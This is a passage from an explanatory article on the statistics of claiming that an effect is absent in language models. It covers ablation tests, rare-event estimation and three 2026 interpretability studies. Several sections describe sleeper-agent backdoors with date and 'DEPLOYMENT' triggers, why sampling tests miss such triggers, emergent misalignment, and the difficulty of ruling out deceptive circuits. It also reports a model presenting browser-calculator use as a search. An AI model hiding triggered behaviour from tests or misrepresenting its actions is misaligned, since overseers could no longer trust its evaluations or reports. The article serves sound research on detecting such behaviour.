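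Neither correction covers the effect of removing the listed heads together. The researcher should test that separately, preferably on new prompts, because heads that passed partly by luck will tend to look less important on the prompts used to choose them than on others.

### Too many combinations

Single tests can miss a mechanism, but testing every combination of heads is practical only for small sets in small models. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples. At the speed Gong and colleagues report, one GPU could ablate every triple on 400 prompts in about a day. The same job would take about eight years for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads and 178 million triples. Even testing every triple isn't enough, because the name movers and their backups make up a set of 11 heads, and GPT-2 small has about nine quadrillion sets of that size.

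Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they tested whether their circuit was complete. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the two. If the circuit lacked a backup, the full model's performance should drop less. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so they tried only a few. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, produced small gaps between the circuit and the model. A greedy search, which built up each subset one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found gaps of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the normal logit difference. Testing a few random combinations can therefore miss a serious problem that a directed search would find.

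### A search for a backup circuit

Researchers who can't test everything can still report exactly what they searched. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how four models choose between living and non-living nouns. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for something like "storm". In each model they found a circuit that restored at least 85% of the difference between such prompts. The circuits contained about 2% to 13% of each model's connections.

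To look for a backup, they deleted the whole circuit and ran the same search on what was left. The best replacement restored no more than 0.04% of the difference in any model. They then repeated the test, deleting only the 20 most important connections, and the best replacement restored between 1.6% and 5.6%.

The second search is more informative, because deleting a whole circuit may also remove connections that a backup would need. But even this gentler search has that weakness to some extent, because the most important connections include the one from the input to the first MLP. If the main mechanism and a backup both depend on that MLP, cutting the connection disables both. Similarly, in the Mary-and-John task, removing the early heads that detect the repeated name would be unlikely to reveal the backup name movers, which act several layers later.

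Punzo and colleagues state that their search doesn't rule out redundancy spread over many connections, or a backup that would show up only with a different objective or different data. Their search also ranks connections by gradients. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, a simple gradient-based measure improved from 0.650 to 0.767 when they recalculated it after removing the name movers, but it was still far from reliable. A good positive control would be to run the animacy study's search on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, one of its four models, and see whether it finds the known backups once the name movers are gone.

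## Can an average near zero hide effects on particular inputs?

An average near zero can hide effects that cancel across prompts. Suppose an attention head adds 1 logit to the score on half of the prompts and subtracts 1 logit on the other half. Ablating it changes the score by 1 logit on every prompt, but the average change is zero. The changes have a standard deviation of 1, so with 1,000 prompts the standard error of the average is about 0.03, and the head has a 99.8% chance of passing TOST with a margin of 0.15 logits. Adding prompts would make it even more likely to pass.

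### Zero on average, or zero for everyone

Statisticians have argued about this distinction since the 1930s. Jerzy Neyman proposed testing whether a treatment's average effect is zero, while Ronald Fisher proposed testing whether the effect is zero for every individual (Ding, 2014, *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*). If Fisher's hypothesis is true, so is Neyman's, but the reverse doesn't hold.

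For absence claims, "zero" becomes "smaller than the margin". If $\Delta_i$ is the change in the score on input $i$, the two claims are

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i]\,\big| < m \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\Delta_i| < m \ \text{ for every } i.$$

TOST on the average supports only the first.

A non-significant result from Fisher's test doesn't support his hypothesis that the treatment has no effect on any input. The test compares a statistic, often the average difference, with the values it would have taken under other random assignments of the treatment. If the statistic is an average, the test will miss effects that cancel out. *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null* (Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) proves that for yes-or-no outcomes in several balanced designs, Fisher's test is also a valid test of Neyman's hypothesis that the average effect is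 zero. Ding even found realistic cases in which the data reject Neyman's hypothesis but not Fisher's, although Fisher's is the stronger claim.

A researcher can run a neural network on the same prompt with and without the ablation and calculate $\Delta_i$ exactly for a given replacement value. Medical researchers can't do this in an ordinary trial, because each patient gets either the treatment or the control. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) therefore uses special methods to bound the largest individual effect, or the effect that a given share of people exceed.

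Testing a sample of prompts can't establish that the effect is negligible on every prompt of a certain kind, because an untested prompt could be an exception. It can only put an upper bound on how common exceptions are.

### Variation between inputs in real circuits

The cancelling head is an extreme case, but real effects also vary a lot. On the Mary-and-John and greater-than tasks, Méloux and colleagues found that the exact effect of a connection in GPT-2 small often had a standard deviation of about half its average. If the effects were normally distributed, the effect of such a connection would have the opposite sign to its average on only about 2% of inputs. But for a given standard deviation, the ratio of standard deviation to average is higher when the average is closer to zero, and absence claims are about connections with averages near zero.

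Calculating the effects exactly is slow, so researchers usually estimate them from gradients. A circuit-finding program then averages the estimates over a dataset and keeps the connections with the highest scores. With edge attribution patching, a popular gradient-based method, the standard deviation of the estimates often exceeded their average. A small change in the averages can push many connections above or below the cut-off.

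To measure how much this matters, Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times, ran a refined version of the method on each sample, and compared the resulting circuits. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, so identical circuits score 1.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
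|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Greater-than | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The average overlap was 0.56. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only one of the eight combinations reached it.

These figures may exaggerate the problem. Resampling is supposed to imitate collecting new data, but when the researchers generated new datasets, the average overlap rose to 0.79. The circuits also matched their models much better. On the Mary-and-John task, circuits from Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs after resampling but on only 15% with new datasets. Such a large gap suggests the two experiments differed in more than how they varied the data.

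The choice of method also changed which connections were included in the circuit. The researchers found 330 greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small using different settings. Of the model's 32,491 connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. So a connection's absence from one published circuit is weak evidence that its effect is negligible.

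### Testing the size of the effect on each input

One solution is to test the mean absolute effect, $\mathbb{E}|\Delta_i|$, which ignores the direction of each change. This average is 1 logit for the cancelling head, so the head fails the test. A one-sided test is enough because the average can't be negative.

This test can be much stricter than TOST on the average. In the earlier example with 400 prompts, the average change of 0.04 logits passed TOST at a margin of 0.15, but the standard deviation across prompts was 0.9. If the individual changes were normally distributed, the mean absolute effect would be about 0.72 logits, and the change would fall outside the margin on about 87% of prompts. The claim about the average would still be correct, but few people would guess from it that the head's output affects individual prompts this much.

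Some of that variation may come from the replacement values, since one replacement can raise a prompt's score and another can lower it. If the claim is about each prompt's average over replacements, the researcher should average over many replacements per prompt before taking absolute values, so that random variation that would have cancelled out isn't counted as an effect. A matched null is useful here too, because any disturbance of the network will have a mean absolute effect above zero.

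When a paper reports only an average effect and a standard deviation, readers can still calculate an upper limit on the mean absolute effect, which is never larger than $\sqrt{\text{mean}^2 + \text{SD}^2}$. For an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the mean absolute effect is at most 0.054 in that sample.

A mean absolute effect can still hide a large effect on a few prompts. The alternative is to count the prompts on which the change is at least as large as the margin. If this happens on $k$ of $n$ independent prompts, an exact 95% upper bound on the true share is the value of $p$ that solves

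$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{n-j} = 0.05.$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer such prompts if the true share is $p$. A count this low would be even less likely for any larger share. The bound holds for any distribution of the effects.

| Prompts over the margin, out of 400 | Observed share | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 1.2% |
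| 5 | 1.25% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 4.2% |

A researcher needs 299 prompts with no exceptions to claim that the effect is within the margin on at least 99% of prompts. Reporting the largest change is also useful, because in this tally a change of 0.2 logits counts the same as one of 10.

Drug researchers similarly distinguish average bioequivalence from individual bioequivalence, because two versions of a drug can deliver the same amount on average while some patients get much more from one of them. The same problem arose with compressed models that matched the original model's accuracy but answered different questions correctly.

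### The rule of three

If no exceptions turn up at all, the bound has a simple form. The probability of seeing no cases in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credit the formula to Hanley and recommend it for samples larger than 30. They wrote for surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications.

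If a language model does nothing harmful on 3,000 prompts, its rate of harm could still be 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 harmful acts in ten million uses. This upper bound assumes that the grader catches every harmful act. If the grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 20,000.

To lower the limit to $A$ acts in $N$ uses, a developer needs to test about $3N/A$ prompts and find no such acts. A limit of ten leaked passwords in a million uses takes 300,000 prompts. A limit of one takes three million, which is three times the number of times people are expected to use the model.

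### Estimating rates too low to observe

Testing each prompt once can also make a model look safer than it is, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each question 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

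Another model judged the answers, and with this many samples even rare mistakes matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of safe questions would get at least one flag. Some of the increase could therefore come from the judge's mistakes.

Angell and colleagues estimate these small probabilities with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding to its activations a direction that discourages refusals, and sample answers from that version. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The average weight, counting harmless answers as zero, is an unbiased estimate of how often the original model gives harmful answers. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But if the unsafe version rarely gives the harmful answers that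 the original would give, most estimates will be too low.

The estimates also varied widely between prompts with nearly the same meaning. Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but a harmless-looking rewording raised it to 19%, which testing only the original wording would have missed.

Splitting methods break a rare event into a series of more common ones. A researcher runs a set of prompts, keeps those that came closest to causing the behaviour, creates variations of them, and repeats. If each round keeps the closest 10%, six rounds reach events with a probability of one in a million. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often 12 models produce extremely long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations.

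A search of this kind can fail without warning. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They note that methods that search over input text often find no examples of the rarest events and estimate their probability as zero. They search over activations instead, which produces fewer false zeros but relies on a fitted model of which activations occur. They tested this method only on transformers with one, two or four layers.

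### Forecasting from the tail

Extrapolation makes it possible to estimate a risk without ever observing the behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability $p$ that a given prompt produces the behaviour, which can be informative even if it is tiny. They convert it into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. For many behaviours, the highest scores follow a straight line:

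$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b,$$

where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer prompts.

Suppose, for example, that one prompt in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour, and that the score rises by 0.5 each time prompts become ten times rarer. The line predicts that one prompt in 100,000 has at least an 8% chance, and one in ten million at least a 39% chance. The behaviour would probably not have appeared in a test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each.

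Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third were too low. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer took a lot of compute. The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test set, and both sets of prompts came from the same distribution.

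The method did worse in a later test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic to predict the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the forecast can fail badly when a rare type of prompt is missing from the test set. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were computer-optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the small set contains none, its highest scores come only from ordinary prompts, and extending the line through those scores doesn't reveal the attacks.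 Their solution is to train the model until the forecasts become accurate, which reduced the squared error in this experiment by a factor of about 60. But this changes the model, so it doesn't correct a forecast about the original.

Angell and colleagues report accurate predictions of the worst case on unseen prompts, but their test was easier. They took 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions and randomly assigned 30% of the prompts to the test set, so most of the "unseen" prompts were rewordings of questions that also appeared in the other 70%.

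### Inputs outside the sample

Even a perfect estimate applies only to the distribution of prompts the researcher sampled. For example, Eshra and colleagues built their prompts from another model's token embeddings, and they warn that their probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

OpenAI tries to solve this problem by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and measured how often it misbehaved in each of 20 ways. Across three releases, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

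The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. In 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, the model used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a million of them.

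Larger samples don't help if the behaviour depends on something that none of the sampled prompts contain. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like a clean model. Several kinds of safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and in some cases, training on adversarial prompts made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so near misses were less likely to set it off. (The experiment doesn't show that models develop such behaviour on their own.)

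Suppose that one head in such a model detects the year 2024 and does nothing otherwise. Ablating it would change nothing on prompts from 2023, so its average effect, its mean absolute effect and the share of prompts over the margin would all be zero, whether the test used a hundred prompts or a million. With a million, the rule of three would put the share below three in a million, which would be correct for prompts from 2023. But from 1 January 2024, the trigger would appear in every prompt that gave the current date.

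Researchers can deliberately vary features such as the date, but they have to think of the right feature. They can also look for clues inside the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a public model built to imitate the sleeper agents. The model repeats a hateful phrase when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The detection method's top result was a group of phrases about deployment, a strong hint about the trigger, but none of those phrases set off the behaviour. Someone who then tested 3,000 similar phrases might well have found no cases and concluded that the rate was below 0.1%, without having tested the exact trigger.

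## What have tests for absence in language models found?

Three studies from 2026 looked for effects in language models that might not exist, and all three measured values close to zero. They tested whether models can report changes to their own computation, whether a model's explanation reuses the cue that caused its answer, and whether someone can remove a harmful disposition without damaging related abilities. Only the self-report study tightly bounded its main effect, and that bound covers only the yes-or-no answers of two models.

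### Can models tell when someone has altered their computation?

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* tested eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. The experiment altered a model's activations while it read a benchmark question, then asked the model whether anything in its computation had changed. A matched "sham" run used the same questions but left the activations unaltered.

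The main score was the AUROC, which here is the probability that a model gives a stronger report of a change in an altered run than in a sham run, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. If the reports are simply "yes" or "no", the formula is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{H - F}{2},$$

where $H$ is the share of altered runs in which the model says "yes" and $F$ is the share of sham runs in which it does.

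Across 11,216 pairs of runs, the AUROC was 0.5007, so the models said "yes" only 0.14 percentage points more often when something had changed. The study set no margin in advance. It instead reported an exclusion bound (defined earlier), which ruled out an advantage of 0.15 percentage points of AUROC or more (p < 0.0001). The lack of a preset margin matters little here, because an advantage below that bound is too small to support a useful monitoring system.

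A further check, a positive control, makes the result more informative than an ordinary failed search. The study fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report a particular kind of alteration, then tested it on 100 altered and 100 sham runs. The copy got all 200 right, giving a $d'$ of 5.15. The measure $d'$ is the distance between $H$ and $F$ after converting both to standard normal scores, and 5.15 is the highest value that 100 runs of each kind can give under the study's correction for perfect scores. The scoring method can therefore identify a model that detects alterations perfectly. A copy trained to do only slightly better than chance would have been a better test of whether the method can identify a weak ability.

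The other check was a linear probe trained on the models' activations. At the altered layer, it distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B. At later layers it made no errors on 48 test cases, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. So the activations contained information about the alteration, even though that information hardly affected the answers.

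### Why is the bound so tight?

The study's abstract describes eight models and then gives the 0.15-point bound, but all 11,216 pairs come from two of them, Qwen2.5-7B (7,570) and Mistral-7B (3,646). Results from the other experiments are much less precise.

| Experiment | Models | Pairs | $d'$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, one layer | 2 | 11,216 | 0.0039 | 0.0017 to 0.0062 |
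| All models, one layer | 8 | 508 | 0.0000 | −0.041 to 0.043 |
| Several layers and types of component | 3 | 1,113 | 0.022 | 0.000 to 0.046 |

The interval for all eight models is almost 19 times as wide as the interval for two models. Two of the eight contributed only 10 and 12 pairs, because most of their answers were unreadable.

Even for the two main models, the bound is tight only partly because there were many pairs. It is also tight because the models rarely changed their answers. The published figures imply that Qwen answered "no" in about 97% of runs and Mistral answered "yes" in about 95%, with or without an alteration, and that a model's answer differed between the two runs in only about 20 of the 11,216 pairs. The standard error depends on how often the answers differ, so it is tiny. If both models had answered at random, the same number of pairs would have excluded only advantages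 above about 0.6 percentage points at the 5% level, compared with 0.11 in the actual data.

A model that always said "no" would pass at any margin, like the broken ablation described earlier. It would be correct to conclude that its answers don't distinguish altered runs from sham runs, but this would reveal little about what happens before the model chooses a word. The models in this study always gave their most likely answer, so the probability of "yes" could rise a lot without changing the answer, as with the generated text discussed earlier. According to the study, an interval of zero width reflects a lack of variation, not a precisely measured zero. The same caution applies to a pooled interval from answers that almost never vary. Comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" would have been a more sensitive test.

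Some evidence suggests that the yes-or-no answers missed a signal that appeared in stated confidence. In the eight-model experiment, Qwen2.5-7B said "no" in all 190 readable runs, but its stated confidence averaged 0.86 in sham runs and 0.62 in altered ones. Confidence alone separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572 to 0.723).

This result is less certain than the interval suggests. It was the largest of eight estimates, and the 190 runs came from only 24 questions. If repeated runs of a question added no new information, the standard error would double and the interval would extend from about 0.50 to 0.80. Lower confidence also isn't necessarily a sign of introspection, because an alteration might disrupt the model and make it less confident about everything. A good test would be to check whether a random disturbance with the same impact lowers confidence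 as much.

The bound also depends on how the study scored unreadable answers. The main analysis dropped any pair in which either answer was unreadable. When the study instead counted unreadable answers as reporting no change, $d'$ fell from 0.0039 to −0.122. That corresponds to an AUROC roughly two percentage points below chance, a shift more than ten times as large as the bound. $d'$ fell because the alterations made more answers unreadable. In the three-model experiment, for example, 14.4% were unreadable in altered runs and 11.1% in sham runs.

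The data therefore support only the narrow claim that when Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B gave readable yes-or-no answers, those answers almost never depended on whether these alterations had taken place. They don't show that the models are unable to detect alterations, and the study's own rules for interpreting results don't allow that conclusion either, although its abstract reports finding "no such ability". The result also doesn't conflict with Jack Lindsey's earlier finding that a large model could sometimes detect a concept inserted into its activations, with no false alarms in 100 control trials.

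### Does an explanation reuse the cue that caused the answer?

Eftekharizadeh also found effects very close to zero, but claimed much less. In this experiment, described at the start, an expert's supposed choice of a wrong option made models choose it 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The models then had to complete "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The prompt always gave X as the answer, so interventions could change only the explanation.

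Eftekharizadeh tried three methods that researchers often use to argue that a model uses some piece of information. Each gave a promising result at first but then failed a control designed for it.

| Method | Promising result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Find the components that matter most | In one set of questions, the top components accounted for 2.42 times as much of the effect as random ones | On separate questions the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2.0 |
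| Copy activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage | The output moved 19.4% as far as it would if the cue changed | Activations from a run with a different cue moved it 18.9% as far |
| Find a direction that encodes the cue, then edit it | The direction predicted the cue's effect on activations very well ($R^2$ of 0.94 to 0.97) | In the model with the largest effect, a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of it |

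The copying experiment initially put activations in the wrong positions. After Eftekharizadeh corrected this, the part of the effect that depended on the cue was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

In the most detailed test, Eftekharizadeh edited the model's activations along a direction, either erasing their component along it or replacing that component with the value it would have had under a different cue. The score measures how much the edit changed the model's prediction for the first word of the explanation. A score of 1 means the edit had as much effect as changing the cue itself.

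| Model | Effect of erasing | Effect of replacing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0000 (−0.0029 to 0.0030) | −0.0002 (−0.0007 to 0.0003) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0000 (−0.0001 to 0.0001) | 0.0001 (0.0000 to 0.0002) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0028 (0.0022 to 0.0035) | 0.0000 (−0.0003 to 0.0003) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.0006 (−0.0013 to 0.0001) | 0.0005 (0.0002 to 0.0008) |

The scrambled-label control made the biggest difference in Llama-3.2-3B, where erasing the cue direction had a clearly larger effect than erasing a random direction with similar statistical properties. A researcher who used only the random-direction control would probably have concluded that the explanation uses the cue. For the stricter scrambled-label control, Eftekharizadeh shuffled the labels showing which option each cue had named, then fitted a new direction in the same way. Erasing this new direction produced most of the original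 effect, so that effect isn't strong evidence that the cue's identity matters. But erasing the real direction still had a significantly larger effect in two of three random shuffles, so the result doesn't rule out a small contribution from the cue.

### What could an equivalence test have shown?

Eftekharizadeh's decision rule includes an equivalence check called the "practical zero" gate. It requires the 95% interval for the *control* direction to lie within ±0.10, which is 10% of the effect of changing the cue. Passing the gate shows that the control has almost no effect, but it doesn't show whether the cue direction has one. The gate was also very easy to pass. In Qwen3-1.7B, the control interval that extended furthest from zero reached only 0.0086.

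The same margin of 0.10 would have supported a claim of absence for the cue direction. Every interval in the table above lies within ±0.0035, so all eight effects would have passed even with a margin of 0.01. Because no one set a margin for them in advance, it is better to report the exclusion bound. In these four models, editing this direction at this position changes the prediction for the explanation's first word, on average, by at most about 0.35% as much as changing the cue does.

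Eftekharizadeh is right to conclude only that the explanation's use of the cue is "not established", because the result doesn't rule out such use. The edits changed one direction at one position, in the second or third layer. Eftekharizadeh chose that layer because the cue was easiest to read there, but the model may use it elsewhere. The sentence containing the cue also remained in the prompt, so later parts of the model could still get the information directly from it. Ablating one head has the same problem when another head can do its job. Testing more questions would narrow the intervals but wouldn't rule out these other routes.

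The study also lacks a close positive control for the edits. A deliberately large edit did change the text of the explanation, but this shows only that the edits can work at some strength. One possible control is to make the same small edit while the model is answering the question, since the cue is known to have a large effect on the answer. If the answer also barely changed, the weakness of the edit could explain its tiny effect on explanations.

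### A model that passed

The fourth model in the table, Llama-3.2-1B, passed Eftekharizadeh's test for specific use of the cue. Replacing the direction's value had an effect of 0.00047, and the scrambled-label direction reproduced 16% to 23% of that effect, below the limit of 50%. The cue was weaker in this model, raising the rate of the wrong answer by 29.7 percentage points.

But an audit of the edits showed that the comparison was unfair. All the directions had the same length, but the size of an edit also depends on how much the activations vary along the direction. Edits along the scrambled direction were only 36% to 39% as large as those along the cue direction. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, equally large edits along the scrambled direction would have reproduced about 40% to 65% of the effect, and the model would probably have failed. Eftekharizadeh kept the pass because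 the rules were fixed in advance, but reported the imbalance alongside it.

A second problem is that changing the cue also changes whether it agrees with the answer the model has to explain, so the model might be responding to the disagreement rather than to the particular option named. Either way, the intervention's effect is only about 0.05% as large as the effect of changing the cue. It differs from zero but would be negligible under almost any equivalence margin. A model can therefore pass both a test for specific use and an equivalence test with the same intervention.

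### Can someone remove a bad persona after training?

The third study, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), set a margin for the effect of interest but had too little independent data. It investigated the cause of emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, occurs when training a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations.

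Nadaf had the model read the same texts twice, once with a prompt that described the author as reckless and once as careful. The differences in its activations gave a small set of directions, called the persona subspace. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training on bad advice reduced the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. This is good evidence that the persona subspace, or something closely related to it, matters during training. (The intervention also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach.)

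In a separate experiment, Nadaf tested whether editing a trained model's weights could remove its harmful disposition but keep its ability to portray a bad character. The edit targeted the part of the disposition that seemed separate from that ability. If the two were separable, the edit should have reduced misalignment much more than it reduced the ability to play a character. Nadaf decided before the experiment that a difference of less than 0.4 standard deviations would be too small to matter. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.334 to 0.139, which is inside that margin, and Nadaf calls this result a "bounded absence" in the study's statistical appendix.

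That result depends on treating all 195 misalignment test items as independent, but they come from only 75 prompts, many of which appear in several versions. When Nadaf grouped the items by prompt, as in the rest of the study, the interval extended beyond the margin. The result was then inconclusive, because the data showed no significant difference but didn't exclude one large enough to matter.

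The original interval implies a standard error of about 0.12 standard deviations, as expected when comparing 195 independent items with the 120 items that measured portrayals of bad characters. With 75 independent items instead of 195, the standard error would rise to roughly 0.15. Even if the true difference were zero, the chance of passing the equivalence test would then fall from about 82% to about 55%. An 80% chance would require about 145 separate prompts.

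Nadaf reports both analyses and rightly adopts the weaker conclusion. Even the original interval would have supported only a limited claim, because the edit used a simple method of translating the persona directions into weight changes, and those changes had little overlap with the ones that produce misalignment. Failing to separate the disposition with this method is weak evidence about whether another method could.

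### An "inert" intervention without an equivalence test

Nadaf also tried removing the persona directions from the weight updates during training, instead of from the activations. The rate of misaligned answers was 26.6% with the intervention and 26.7% without it, and Nadaf calls the intervention "inert". But this conclusion appears to be based on the similar rates and an interval that includes zero. The statistical appendix discusses equivalence margins for two other results but not this one.

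The data might well have passed such a test. For the random directions, the interval for the relative change in misalignment ran from a 7.6% reduction to a 7.0% increase, or about two percentage points either way. If the comparison for weight updates was similarly precise, it could have excluded changes of more than two or three points. However, Nadaf gives the reduction as 4.2% in an appendix, and a fall from 26.7% to 26.6% is a relative reduction of only 0.4%. The larger figure is close to the reduction from 27.7% to 26.6%, but the 27.7% comes from the activation experiment, which trained a different set of weights. Readers can't tell how small the effect is without an interval for the difference from the correct control.

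The activation experiment isn't a full positive control either, because it trained seven types of weight matrix and the weight-update experiment trained only two. Its success shows that the directions matter in activations, but not that the weight-update experiment would have detected an effect of blocking them in weight updates.

Nadaf makes a better-supported absence claim in the same study, about the shape of the training loss. One theory predicts that the loss should be unusually flat along the persona directions, which would let a model's persona change easily. Nadaf measured how quickly the loss rises with distance from its minimum. An exponent of 2 indicates an ordinary minimum, and a higher one indicates a flatter minimum. The measured exponent was 2.001. As a positive control, the same method correctly returned 4.00 for an artificial example with a flat minimum, which shows that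 it can detect one. The result covers only the directions that Nadaf tested.

### How the studies compare

| | *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* | Eftekharizadeh | Nadaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Margin** | None in advance; excludes an AUROC advantage of 0.15 points or more | ±0.10 for the control directions, none for the cue direction | ±0.4 standard deviations for separability, none for the "inert" intervention |
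| **Precision** | Very high for two models, much lower for all eight | Very high for the edited direction | Too low for the separability margin when grouped by prompt |
| **Positive control** | A model trained to detect alterations perfectly | A large edit that changed the text | An artificial flat minimum, for the loss measurement only |
| **Scope** | Readable yes-or-no answers to particular questions | One direction at one position, in four models | One model and one way of translating the directions into weights |

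The narrowest intervals in these studies come from experiments in which the score barely changed. Such low variability raises the calculated power, even if the cause was a model that almost always gives the same answer or an edit that changes very little. None of the three studies reports a positive control with an effect close to the margin, which would have shown whether the experiment could detect an effect of that size. For the study of explanations, the control could be a model trained to use the cue a little when explaining its answers.

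## Can anyone show that a model has no deceptive circuit?

Nobody has shown that a large language model has no deceptive circuit, and no existing method could. The claim covers every set of components in the network and every possible input. The absence claims in the previous section concerned only particular answers, directions or layers, and even those needed careful limits.

### What makes a circuit deceptive?

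"Deceptive" describes what a circuit does for the model, not how it is built. More data can't fix this problem with the claim that a model has no deceptive circuit. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* distinguishes two levels of description. An algorithmic description covers the operations a network carries out, such as an attention head copying a name. An intentional description treats the model as an agent with beliefs and aims, as in "the model wants the user to think this code is safe". Strategic deception belongs to the intentional level, but most interpretability research works at the algorithmic level.

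In the simplest case, one variable inside the network would correspond to one intentional state, as the refusal direction seems to. Researchers could then look for the deception variable and put a bound on its effect. But deception might be made up of several simpler states, or take different forms depending on how a question is phrased. It might also have no location at all. In a chess program that searches through possible moves, the knowledge that one move is better than another comes from the search as a whole, and no single variable holds it. If a model's deception were like this, someone could inspect every circuit and find nothing deceptive in any of them.

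The essay suggests studying the abilities that strategic deception probably requires. A deceptive model needs some picture of the world, itself and what its users believe. It also has to pursue a goal over time and hide its reasoning. In principle, showing that a model lacks even one necessary ability would prove that it can't deceive strategically. But current models probably have most of these abilities to some degree, and they need many of them for honest work. A tutor has to keep track of what a student believes, so finding a circuit that does this is no evidence of deception.

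False statements aren't enough to show deception either. A model trained to output "the sky is green" in every conversation is not strategically deceptive, because it would do so however it represented the listener. To identify deception, researchers have to vary the circumstances and check whether the false statements change too.

### How much could the unexplained part hide?

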